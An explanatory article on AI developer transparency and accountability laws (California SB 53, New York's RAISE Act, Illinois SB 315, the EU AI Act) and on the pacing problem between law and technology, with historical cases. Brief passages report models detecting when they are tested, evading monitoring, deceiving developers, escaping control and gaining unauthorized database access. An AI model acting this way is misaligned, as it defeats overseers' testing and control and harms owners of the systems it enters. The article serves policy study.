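# Transparency and accountability requirements for AI developers: what law can require and why it trails the technology

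## What transparency and accountability mean, and which laws require them

Transparency and accountability requirements for AI developers are legal duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. Depending on the law, a company must publish how it manages its models' most serious risks, report serious incidents to a public authority, or let outsiders check its work. California enacted the first American statute of this kind in September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since passed their own. The European Union imposes similar duties through its broader AI Act, whose rules for the most powerful general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

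### What developers know and outsiders do not

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes foundation models as general-purpose technologies that take a great deal of data and computing power to produce and can then support many different applications. Frontier models are the most capable foundation models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so the American state laws instead treat a foundation model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The company that trains the model is its developer. A hospital or software firm that builds the finished model into a product is a deployer, and the state laws place no duty on it in that role.

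Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. A customer usually sees only the outputs, not the weights or the training data. The developer has both, along with the results of its own tests, records of how people use the model, and newer versions that it runs internally before release.

Bommasani and colleagues found that the industry had not settled on norms for disclosure. Outsiders knew too little about where training data came from, how developers kept models safe and secure, how they tested them before release, and what effects the models had afterward. The working group itself relied heavily on documents written by developers when it argued that the evidence of weapons risk had grown. OpenAI had reported in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Anthropic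 had disclosed in May that it had added safeguards to its model Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. State officials would have had few other ways to learn either fact if the companies had not disclosed it.

Developers' knowledge is limited too, and a duty to disclose brings out only what they have found. Bommasani and colleagues cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested, so test results may understate what a model will do in ordinary use.

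The state laws target a narrow range of harms, which they call catastrophic risk. *California SB 53* (2025), read here in AGORA's archive copy, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

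Biased or false answers, the everyday failures of AI, generally fall outside that definition. Yet Bommasani and colleagues, following an international scientific review of AI safety, counted bias and unreliability among the risks with established evidence, and put AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control among those where the evidence was still growing. The laws' focus on the second group makes more sense if one of their purposes is to produce the missing evidence.

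### Two different things

Transparency means making information available to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Accountability requires more than disclosure. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office or even a journalist.

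Scholars have disagreed about the last condition. Some thought that reporting, justifying and debating were enough. Bovens held that a sanction must at least be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information. The sanction does not have to be imposed, and it does not have to be a fine; the collapse of a public reputation counts. Someone other than the forum can impose it, as when an audit office exposes waste and leaves the punishment to parliament.

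Bovens was writing about the institutions of the European Union, but the definition also applies fairly well to companies. He traced the concept to 1085, when William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed, and observed that in modern usage authorities answer to citizens instead. Under frontier AI law, as in 1085, private owners give an account to the state. In a later paper, *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguished accountability as a virtue, a quality for which people praise an organization, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can hold the organization to account. A legislature can enact the mechanism but not the virtue, which any company can claim.

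A company that publishes everything, including its safety plan, every test result and every near miss, is entirely transparent. On Bovens's definition, it is still not accountable at all if no authority has the job of reading the documents, nobody can demand an answer, and nothing happens to the company if the documents reveal recklessness. Real cases are seldom this clear, since a hostile press can act as a forum and bad publicity is a consequence. But a company that publishes by choice can leave things out or stop publishing. Before SB 53, the leading developers published safety frameworks, which are their plans for finding, measuring and reducing catastrophic risk. The California Legislature found, in the opening section of the statute, that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently.

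Now suppose that a company publishes nothing and reports secretly to a regulator who can question it, judge its answers and fine it. This arrangement meets all of Bovens's conditions, and the public learns nothing. The secrecy can be useful, because a detailed account of how a model evaded its monitoring could help the next attacker. But it also prevents citizens from judging whether the regulator is diligent or lax.

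SB 53 combines parts of both arrangements. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework and comply with it or face a penalty. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The statute exempts these summaries from California's public records law. Starting in January 2027, the Office will send the Legislature an annual, anonymized report on the incidents it has reviewed, but the statute requires no such report on the summaries.

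### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California adopted this design after a more demanding bill failed. State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. It would also have required annual independent audits, incident reports within 72 hours and the ability to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only large and expensive models and so could give the public a "false sense of security."

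Newsom then asked three academics and policy experts, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a report on how the state should govern the technology. Their working group published it in June 2025, took no position on any bill, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify." The group argued partly from history. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research into their products, and the energy industry's internal documents had recorded climate risks that the public heard about much later. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to attribute the same motives to AI companies. They argued that the people closest to a technology understand it best but also have an interest in how others see it, so lawmakers should draw on industry's expertise and have independent parties check its claims. They recommended disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower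 protections and a system for reporting harm.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an approach in which the state trusts developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, but empowers public bodies to verify their claims. The study presents this as a way to ease an "evidence dilemma," in which legislatures risk entrenching rules that do not work if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. Disclosure provides evidence for later rules without locking in much beforehand.

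On July 9, 2025, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he would expand a pending bill, SB 53, along these lines. A California State Assembly committee analysis listed civil society groups, labor and Anthropic as supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after his veto, and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

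According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law dropped the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, duties that began before training, annual audits, 72-hour deadline, and fines of up to 10 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones. Like the earlier bill, SB 53 applies only to models that take enormous computing power to train, a limit Newsom had criticized. The Legislature conceded in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future.

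The statute relies more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. A large frontier developer must describe its approach to using outside assessors and disclose how involved they were with each new model, but it need not hire any. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper, argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The text of the law largely supports this criticism as it applies to the safety framework.

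Defenders reply that this is the right place to begin. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandated transparency can keep up with a technology that changes this fast, while prescriptive rules cannot. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step but concede that California must strengthen its means of evaluating models. Their lead writer also helped write the 2025 report and so has some stake in its doctrine. In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification and kill switches, according to Moses's *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (2026). Both ideas are similar to proposals in the failed SB 1047.

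### The laws side by side

New York narrowed its law in a similar way. As signed by Governor Kathy Hochul in December 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act required annual audits, prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments of March 27, 2026 removed the audits and the prohibition, cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and copied much of California's wording. The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

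Illinois then used the same template in SB 315, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, but restored the requirement for independent audits. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois is the first state to require them. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, and the audit and safety framework requirements take effect a year later.

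The EU AI Act's *Article 55* sets out the main duties in Europe. They apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning those whose advanced capabilities could have large effects across the EU on health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

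In the table, a model report is the document a developer publishes with a new model, often called a system card or model card. It describes the model's uses and restrictions and, for large developers, its risk tests. The three states' laws define a critical safety incident as any of four events: theft of, or tampering with, model weights that leads to injury or death; harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass; loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone; or a model deceiving its developer, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

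| Law | Who is covered | What the developer publishes | What it reports | Who checks | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Model report; safety framework (large developers) | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life; summaries of internal-use risk (large developers) | Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports; no required audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
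| New York RAISE Act, as amended (from January 2027) | Same as California | Same as California | Incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if danger is imminent; internal-use summaries and an ownership statement (large developers) | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to make rules; no required audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same as California | Model report; from January 2028, safety framework and redacted audit report (large developers) | Same as New York | State emergency management agency and attorney general; yearly independent audit from 2028 | Same as New York |
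| EU AI Act, Article 55 (duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | No public document under this article | Serious incidents, without undue delay | European Commission, through its AI Office | Up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; corrective measures |

California's law is weakest on one of Bovens's conditions, the forum's power to ask questions. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and must review those on incidents, but the statute gives it no power to demand further documents or examine a model. The attorney general can sue, but first needs some reason to suspect a violation. The Commission, by contrast, can request documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and order the developer to reduce a risk. Yet Article 55 itself doesn't require publication, and it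 places what the Commission learns under confidentiality rules. The European arrangement is closer to one in which a company reports in secret to a regulator with enforcement powers.

The three states' main penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish a model report and notify the state of critical safety incidents, but it faces none of the fines in the table for failing to do so.

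Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere in the country. The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI, only a voluntary accord between the White House and developers and some pending proposals. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that one proposal, the draft Great American AI Act, would preempt, or displace, state laws on model development for three years.

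## Why law trails technology

Law lag, which writers on technology policy also call the pacing problem, is the delay between a technological change and a fitting legal response. It is measured from when the technology makes some new conduct possible to when the law deals with that conduct adequately. People who disagree about what counts as adequate will disagree about whether there is any lag at all. For example, someone who thinks ordinary negligence law handles AI well enough would not see the lack of an AI statute as a lag.

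Most inventions do not require any change in the law. Lyria Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, gives the example of the electric can opener, which simply saved time. Legal problems come from technologies that let people do something they could not do before, and Bennett Moses sorts these problems into four kinds.

### Four kinds of legal trouble

Sometimes new conduct needs a rule that does not yet exist. Before SB 53, no American statute required AI developers to publish safety frameworks. The missing rule can also be one that promotes a technology. For example, governments have passed special laws requiring health insurers to cover in vitro fertilization to encourage its use.

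In other cases a rule exists but it is unclear how it applies. In vitro fertilization made it possible for one woman to give birth to another woman's genetic child, so a rule that gave custody to "the mother" became ambiguous. Bennett Moses saw a similar problem with the "author" of a computer-generated work. Generative AI has made this an everyday question, since the author might be the person who typed the prompt, the company that trained the model, or nobody. The legal scholar Jack Balkin described the general problem in the title of a 2013 blog post, *Law lives through categories; technology disrupts categories*. Courts can take a while to settle how a category applies. When a divorcing couple in Tennessee fought over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children, the appeals court gave the couple joint control, and the state supreme court held that they were neither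 persons nor property.

A clear rule can also cover the wrong things. The main federal hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without authorization. Ziosi and colleagues report that AI models have gained unauthorized access to outside databases. If no person intended that access, the statute may not apply to anyone, even though the database's owner has suffered the kind of harm Congress wrote it to prevent.

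Finally, a rule becomes obsolete when the facts that justified it change. Some American states once let farmers claim for damage by roaming cattle only if they had fenced their land, a rule meant to protect the open range. Then barbed wire made fences cheap, and the rule no longer protected the range. The threshold of 10^26 operations in the state AI laws could become obsolete in the same way, because it is based on the premise that the most dangerous models take the most computation to train. If developers learn to reach the same capability with less, the threshold will remain in law without its original justification.

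Bennett Moses thinks these defects differ from ordinary bad drafting. A legislature is at fault when it writes a vague rule, but when it fails to foresee an invention, its only fault may be responding slowly.

### Where the delay comes from

Legislators first have to learn that something has changed, and developers hold most of the evidence about frontier models. Legislators then have to agree on what to do, and Congress so far has not. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the state bills as inspiration for a federal bill that it still calls only "possible." Deadlock describes Congress better than it describes the states. In California, much of the delay between SB 1047 and SB 53 came from a real disagreement about which rule was right.

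Statutes often leave the details to an agency, which adds another stage. American federal agencies usually make rules by "notice and comment." The agency publishes a proposal, invites public comment, and then issues a final rule that binds companies as firmly as a statute. Since the early 1990s, many scholars of administrative law have argued that this procedure has "ossified." They say courts, presidents and Congress kept adding demands, especially from the mid-1970s. Judges began to take a "hard look" at agencies' reasoning, so an agency that feared a lawsuit had to build an enormous record before it acted. As a result, these scholars argue, agencies issued needed rules years late or gave up on them.

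The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification?* mentions a worker safety rule that spent three years in White House review, but it warns against arguing from anecdotes. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) examined all 2,792 notice-and-comment rules that the Department of the Interior proposed between 1950 and 1990. If the thesis held, the department should have issued fewer rules after 1975, abandoned more of its proposals, and taken longer to finish the rest. Instead, its average yearly output rose by more than half. The other results were mixed.

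| Department of the Interior | Proposed 1950–1975 | Proposed 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | Nearly 89% | Nearly 88% |
| Final rules issued within about 200 days of the proposal | About 80% | About 40% |
| Final rules issued within a year | About 90% | About 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |

So rulemaking did slow down, but Yackee and Yackee deny that it became too slow, since the department finished about 90 percent of the later rules within two years and fewer than 1 percent took five. The extra time may also have allowed fuller responses to public comments. In 1959 the Park Service could answer comments in one sentence, saying that it had considered all relevant matters. In 1986 it wrote nearly 6,000 words answering comments on a rule about signs and structures in Lafayette Park, across from the White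 House.

Pierce (2012), in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, replied that the study had measured the wrong rules and begun timing them too late. Most rules are routine, and Pierce agreed that agencies can issue those quickly. The ossification thesis is about the hundred or so high-stakes rules each year. Agencies do much of the work on these before the proposal, because courts reject a final rule that the proposal did not foreshadow. Pierce cited a study of 90 Environmental Protection Agency rules in which the agency spent an average of four years preparing the proposal and another year and a half finishing the rule.

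Neither side has conclusive evidence. Pierce conceded that most studies of high-stakes rules had examined only one or a few. Yackee and Yackee conceded that they could not count the rules that agencies were deterred from proposing. But Pierce's argument seems more relevant to AI. A binding federal rule on frontier models would be among the most bitterly contested of its year, and the record of rules on public land and endangered species is weak evidence of how long it would take.

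However, the binding American rules on frontier AI come from the states, where the evidence is more encouraging. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 agency leaders across all 50 states and found that state agencies issue many rules and appear to do so quickly. This is good news for New York, whose new AI office will have the power to make rules. But the leaders were describing their own agencies, and few state rules have opponents as rich as the AI industry.

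Some of those opponents prefer that the gap remain. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California Pushes AI Regulation as Experts Reveal Looming Dangers*, the big AI companies have lobbied aggressively for federal protection from state and local rules. Unless a federal statute replaced those rules, that protection would reopen the gap the states had begun to fill. The industry is not united; Anthropic, for one, supported SB 53. Where such lobbying succeeds, the delay results from politics and has little to do with how fast a legislature can work.

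### Marchant's pacing argument

Gary Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, turned complaints like these into a general argument. With the conclusion that many writers on technology policy now draw from it, it goes as follows:

1. Emerging technologies are developing at an accelerating pace.
2. Legal oversight is not speeding up and may be slowing down, because legislatures are gridlocked, regulation is ossified and courts are slow.
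3. Therefore some problems fall under outdated rules, and others have no meaningful oversight.
4. Therefore governance must move to softer tools, such as standards, codes and pledges.

Marchant's conclusion was broader than the fourth step, since he called for new legal tools and approaches of any kind. A post on the Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes most technology regulation, makes the stronger claim that hard law is gradually giving way to soft law, mainly because of the pacing problem.

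Technology and law have no common unit of speed, which is a problem for the first premise. Bennett Moses criticizes the image of a race for treating the progress of both as measurable. A chip that runs twice as fast does not by itself raise a legal question. The relevant rate is how often people, or now machines, start doing things that existing rules handle badly. In that narrower sense, the premise probably holds for AI. Ziosi and colleagues note that in the year or so after SB 53 passed, hypothetical risks became documented ones, as when models found and exploited previously unknown software flaws.

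Law does not always trail technology. The evidence on rulemaking is mixed, several states have passed laws on frontier AI, and judges can adapt legal rules without waiting for legislators or regulators. For example, the old test for using business records as evidence required an original entry, so computer printouts failed it. When businesses began keeping their records on computers, many courts changed the test.

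Even if both premises were true, the third step would not follow from them alone, because a slow legal system can cope with fast change if its rules are general enough. Bennett Moses recalls Oliver Wendell Holmes mocking a Vermont justice of the peace who could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns. Courts can even anticipate later technology. Meg Leta Jones's *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2017) gives the example of *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court explained that a phone deserves protection because it holds so much of its owner's private life. The same reasoning will cover later devices that hold even more.

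The fourth step is the weakest, because a reader could accept Marchant's first three and still want more hard law. If rules are missing because companies lobbied against them, a voluntary standard leaves those companies in charge. The speed of the technology can also be a reason for more hard law. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that because AI moves quickly, transparency and slow standard-setting may not protect the public from an unexpected danger. It wants federal experts to have the legal authority to plan for and respond to an imminent catastrophe. Officials who already have that authority would not have to wait for Congress.

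### The Collingridge dilemma

Faster lawmaking alone might not keep law from trailing technology, for a reason David Collingridge gave in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know what the harms are while they can still change the technology, and they seldom do. Collingridge wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," and that by the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive.

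Croy (1996) describes Collingridge's example of the car in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered the car's design, but nobody could have predicted what it would do to the air, so even a quick legislature would have had nothing useful to enact. Decades later the harm was plain, but by then so much else depended on the car that changing it meant changing many other things too.

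Collingridge advised making decisions that are easy to correct, because he thought that predicting a technology's effects was hopeless and that strict early rules would therefore be guesses. By his definition, a decision is correctable if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage that they cannot soon undo at small expense. The Technology Liberation Front post describes a different solution as implicit in the dilemma, which is to control new technologies strictly while they are young. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, add that Collingridge's admirers tend to neglect the rest of his advice, which was for societies to keep several technical options open, limit how deeply any one technology becomes entrenched, and resist dogmatic experts.

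If something goes wrong, a developer can withdraw an AI model that it runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies of published weights that other people have downloaded. Publishing the weights therefore needs a stronger justification under Collingridge's principle, even if nobody can yet name the harm it might do.

Croy reasonably objects that if prediction really is hopeless, Collingridge's rule gives no guidance on how much to spend on being able to correct mistakes. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution or the damage that monitoring would prevent. Croy's solution is to treat ignorance as a matter of degree. While people know very little, they should pursue a variety of options and make sure that some are correctable. As their predictions improve, they can justify spending more on safeguards against particular failures. This weakens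 the dilemma without removing it, and it makes early evidence very valuable.

The "evidence dilemma" that Ziosi and colleagues describe closely resembles Collingridge's, but adds that a premature law, like the technology, can become hard to change. Disclosure laws such as SB 53 suit Collingridge's advice fairly well because they help officials discover mistakes early, but correcting those mistakes easily depends on someone being willing to revise the law. Ziosi and colleagues expect the choices California makes at the start of implementation to shape its handling of AI risk for years.

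Recursive self-improvement, in which AI fully automates AI research and its capabilities might then grow explosively, could defeat regulation that relies on learning from evidence. Officials need time to receive a report, understand it and change a rule, and the next dangerous model could arrive before they finish. Ziosi and colleagues list this among the problems that California has yet to address.

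### The case against the lag story

Marchant and Collingridge both describe technology as moving first and law as reacting. Several scholars reject this account and think it serves the political interests of the people who repeat it.

*CRISPR Democracy*, by Sheila Jasanoff, Krishanu Saha and J. Benjamin Hurlbut (Issues in Science and Technology, 2015), criticizes what was left out of the 1975 Asilomar meeting, which many scientists remember as a model of responsible foresight. Leading biologists met there, in California, to agree on safety rules for splicing DNA. The organizers excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda and concentrated on the accidental escape of an organism from a laboratory, a risk that biologists understood well. They set aside the deliberate release of engineered organisms, which later became the subject of a worldwide fight over genetically modified crops. Senator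 Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy "in private."

Many of those scientists also used self-regulation to keep legislators away, and their success explains the absence of a statute. Existing environmental laws already applied to modified crops, but activists had to sue to make American officials comply with them when approving planting. Law had also helped to build the industry. Federal rules required universities to commercialize publicly funded discoveries with economic potential, and patents determined who would profit. The view that law simply lags behind science leaves out this history and gives scientists the first say on which risks count.

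Jones disputes the theory behind the story, which she calls technological determinism, the belief that technology develops independently of society and then changes it. She argues that if this were true, the same technology would cause the same legal upheaval everywhere. Her counterexample is the OncoMouse, a mouse engineered to develop cancer. The United States granted a patent on it, but Canada's Supreme Court refused to allow patents on higher animals, even though the two countries' patent laws had almost identical wording. Jones concludes that whether a technology even counts as new depends on a country's politics and legal culture. Balkin, quoted in Kaminski (2023), similarly objects to calling certain features of a technology "essential" while people are still finding new ways to use it.

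AI fits the critics' account. Governments have subsidized high-performance computing, as Bennett Moses mentions. Trade secret law protects the weights and test results that developers keep secret, so law partly causes lawmakers' ignorance, the first cause of the delay. A legislature can reduce that ignorance by changing the law.

This criticism is strong against the race metaphor but weaker against law lag as defined here. In the OncoMouse case, technology did not dictate the legal answer, but it did force both countries to face a question that no patent office had to consider until someone could engineer a mouse. Bennett Moses similarly points out that nobody needed laws for railways until railways were possible. Jones accepts that starting with a technology and then asking what law it needs "remains a viable method," partly because it can reveal real effects of technology that her own approach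 would miss.

The Technology Liberation Front post retreats to what it calls soft determinism, the view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure. Few of the critics would need to reject that view. Their argument still gives good reason to ask who benefits when someone says that law cannot keep up. The same post reports that Larry Downes, a writer who popularized the idea that technology changes exponentially while law changes incrementally, was generally pleased that law lags behind.

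### Whether AI was ever unregulated

Existing laws applied to AI companies before any legislature had heard of frontier models, so in that sense AI was never unregulated. A company that carelessly sells an AI product that injures someone can be sued for negligence. A company that misleads customers about what its model does can violate consumer protection law, and deliberately lying to get their money may be fraud.

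General law has gaps, though, and some are of Bennett Moses's second kind. Lawyers were already arguing decades ago over whether medical software was a product or a service. An injured patient has to prove that the maker was careless if the software is a service, but may not have to if it is a product. An AI system that gives medical advice raises the same question.

A larger limitation is that tort law mostly applies only after an injury. The injured person then has to work out that a model was responsible and prove it with evidence that the developer largely controls. This is a reasonable way to deal with a defective appliance, but a poor way to learn about a danger that could kill dozens of people the first time it occurs. General law also doesn't usually give anyone a claim over a near miss. A developer would ordinarily break no law if it caught its model helping a tester design a weapon,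 fixed the problem and told nobody.

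## How long the delay has lasted, from steam boilers to AI

Law does not always trail technology, although Larry Downes called the gap between fast technology and slow law "a simple but unavoidable principle of modern life" and an article in The Bridge (2018) repeated the phrase with approval. Congress took 36 years to pass an effective law on exploding steamboats, but American biologists had official safety rules three years after they learned to splice DNA. Britain set a limit on embryo research about 25 years before any laboratory came close to reaching it.

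Each gap below starts when informed people could see the problem, as nearly as the record allows, and ends when a government adopted a rule. Counting from the invention would make almost every law look late, even if the technology did no harm for decades.

### Steamboats

Boilers on American steamboats began exploding in about 1816. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 deaths by 1848. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) reports that steamboat owners opposed regulation, engineers disagreed about why boilers burst, and many members of Congress doubted that the Constitution let them interfere with private property.

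In 1824 the steamboat *Aetna* exploded in New York harbor, killing 13 people. A House bill to look into banning high-pressure boilers failed soon after leaving committee. Alabama required inspections in 1826 and several other states followed, but Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* judges these laws nearly useless because each covered only travel within the state. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis. Congress again passed no rule, but the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate.

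The institute's researchers spent five years on experiments, including blowing up test boilers in a quarry. They disproved a popular theory that water in an overheated boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded. They also showed that adding water to a boiler full of very hot steam lowered the pressure, although many people had believed it caused explosions.

In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati and killed 151 people. Less than three months later the U.S. Congress passed the country's first federal safety law, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. Owners had to have their boilers inspected every six months and post the inspector's certificate on board "for the information of the public." If a boiler burst, courts would presume the owner had been negligent unless the owner proved otherwise.

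This was partly a transparency law, and Langlois and colleagues found that it had no measurable effect on explosions. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent because the act gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler and their only pay was a five-dollar fee from the owner. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them.

Congress tried again in 1852, after seven explosions killed more than 700 people in eight months, by the count in the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. This time the government paid the inspectors, who had to test each boiler every year with water at one and a half times its working pressure and could license engineers and order repairs. From 1853 to 1860, explosions per mile traveled averaged a little over a third of what the earlier trend predicted. Langlois and colleagues credit the law with much of this drop but could not rule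 out other causes. When they reran their test as if the law had started in 1854 or 1856, they still found a drop, though a less certain one.

The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), presented these events as the failure of an unregulated market, which increasingly enlightened federal laws then corrected. Langlois and colleagues object that the market was not failing. By their figures, explosions per mile fell about tenfold between 1825 and 1852 as builders improved pumps, gauges and iron. But travel on the western rivers grew about fortyfold in the same period, and multiplying the two series gives roughly 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1852. The public was therefore hearing of about four times as many disasters, even though each trip had become much safer.

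The delay may have kept Congress from banning the high-pressure engines that steamboats on the western rivers depended on while leaving low-pressure engines alone. Many people in the 1820s thought that high-pressure boilers were the dangerous kind, but a House committee reported in 1832 that low-pressure boilers had injured more people. This possible benefit does not excuse the 14 years between the two acts, because the Franklin Institute had published its findings by 1838. However, only 500 copies were printed beyond the institute's own journal, and few people who ran boilers knew of the findings.

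### Drugs, cars and cigarettes

The first of three steps in American drug law took 27 years. *Part I* of the Food and Drug Administration's history of its own powers counts nearly 100 food and drug bills between 1879 and 1906, when one finally passed. The last push came from Upton Sinclair's meatpacking novel, *The Jungle*. The 1906 act dealt mainly with labels. A company had to disclose heroin or cocaine in a medicine, for example, but did not have to show that the medicine was safe.

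*Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) says that by the 1930s nearly everyone involved knew this law was obsolete, and that by 1937 they had settled most of their arguments over what should replace it. But the bill had been stuck in Congress for five years. Then a Tennessee company sold Elixir Sulfanilamide, an untested liquid form of a new antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous relative of antifreeze. More than 100 people died, many of them children. FDA's *Part II* says that the public outcry reshaped the bill and moved it through Congress. From June 1938, a manufacturer had to prove to the agency that a new drug was safe before selling it.

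The third step followed the thalidomide disaster. Thousands of women in Europe and elsewhere who took the drug during pregnancy gave birth to children with severe malformations. The United States had never approved it, and Hamburg's *Celebrating a Public Health Milestone* credits the vigilance of Frances Kelsey of the FDA. Although the FDA found only 17 American cases, Congress amended the law in October 1962, about a year after the disaster became known.

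A disaster can evidently lead legislators to pass a bill written to solve a different problem. Thalidomide was unsafe, but the 1962 amendments chiefly added a requirement of "substantial evidence" that a drug worked. Senator Estes Kefauver's original bill had also included price controls, which Congress removed.

For cars, a scandal triggered regulation. By the late 1950s, crashes were killing about 40,000 Americans a year. *A Moment in Time* (Weingroff, 2021) describes a 1959 article in which Daniel Patrick Moynihan, later a Labor Department official, argued that people already knew how to build safer cars. Ford had advertised a model with many safety features in 1956, but it sold badly. The Senate opened hearings in March 1965, and Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared that November. Then the press revealed that General Motors had hired private investigators to find something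 to discredit Nader. The company's president apologized at a televised hearing in March 1966. By September, a new law required federal safety standards for new vehicles, and no member of Congress had voted against it on a roll call.

Tobacco is the main warning in the 2025 California report. According to Bommasani and colleagues, researchers had strong evidence by the early 1950s that smoking caused lung cancer. The Surgeon General, the federal government's chief doctor, formally endorsed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required one line on each pack saying that smoking "may be hazardous to your health." Cigarette companies had lobbied for that line and against stronger warnings, including a South Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones. The weak federal rule displaced stronger state measures, a precedent that matters now because Congress is considering preempting state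 AI laws. Much of what the companies knew became public only through lawsuits, which 52 state and territorial attorneys general settled in 1998 for payments of at least $200 billion over 25 years.

The report's other two comparisons, fossil fuels and the early internet, are less about missing statutes. By 1968 a study for the American Petroleum Institute had linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, but in later years the industry publicly stressed uncertainty. Researchers were calling for better security on the early internet by 1976. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released a program that copied itself onto 5 to 10 percent of all connected machines within a day. Congress had passed the federal hacking statute two years before, in time for prosecutors to use it to convict Morris, but the conviction left the security weaknesses in place. By 2002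 they had become very hard to remove.

### Laws that came early or went stale

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act, was written for earlier vehicles and happened to cover cars, though critics of regulation often cite it as a law that strangled a technology in its infancy. It limited road locomotives to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. According to Traffic in Towns' *The growth of motor traffic*, the purpose of these rules was to protect the railways from steam coaches, and the first car in Britain, a Benz, did not arrive until 1888.

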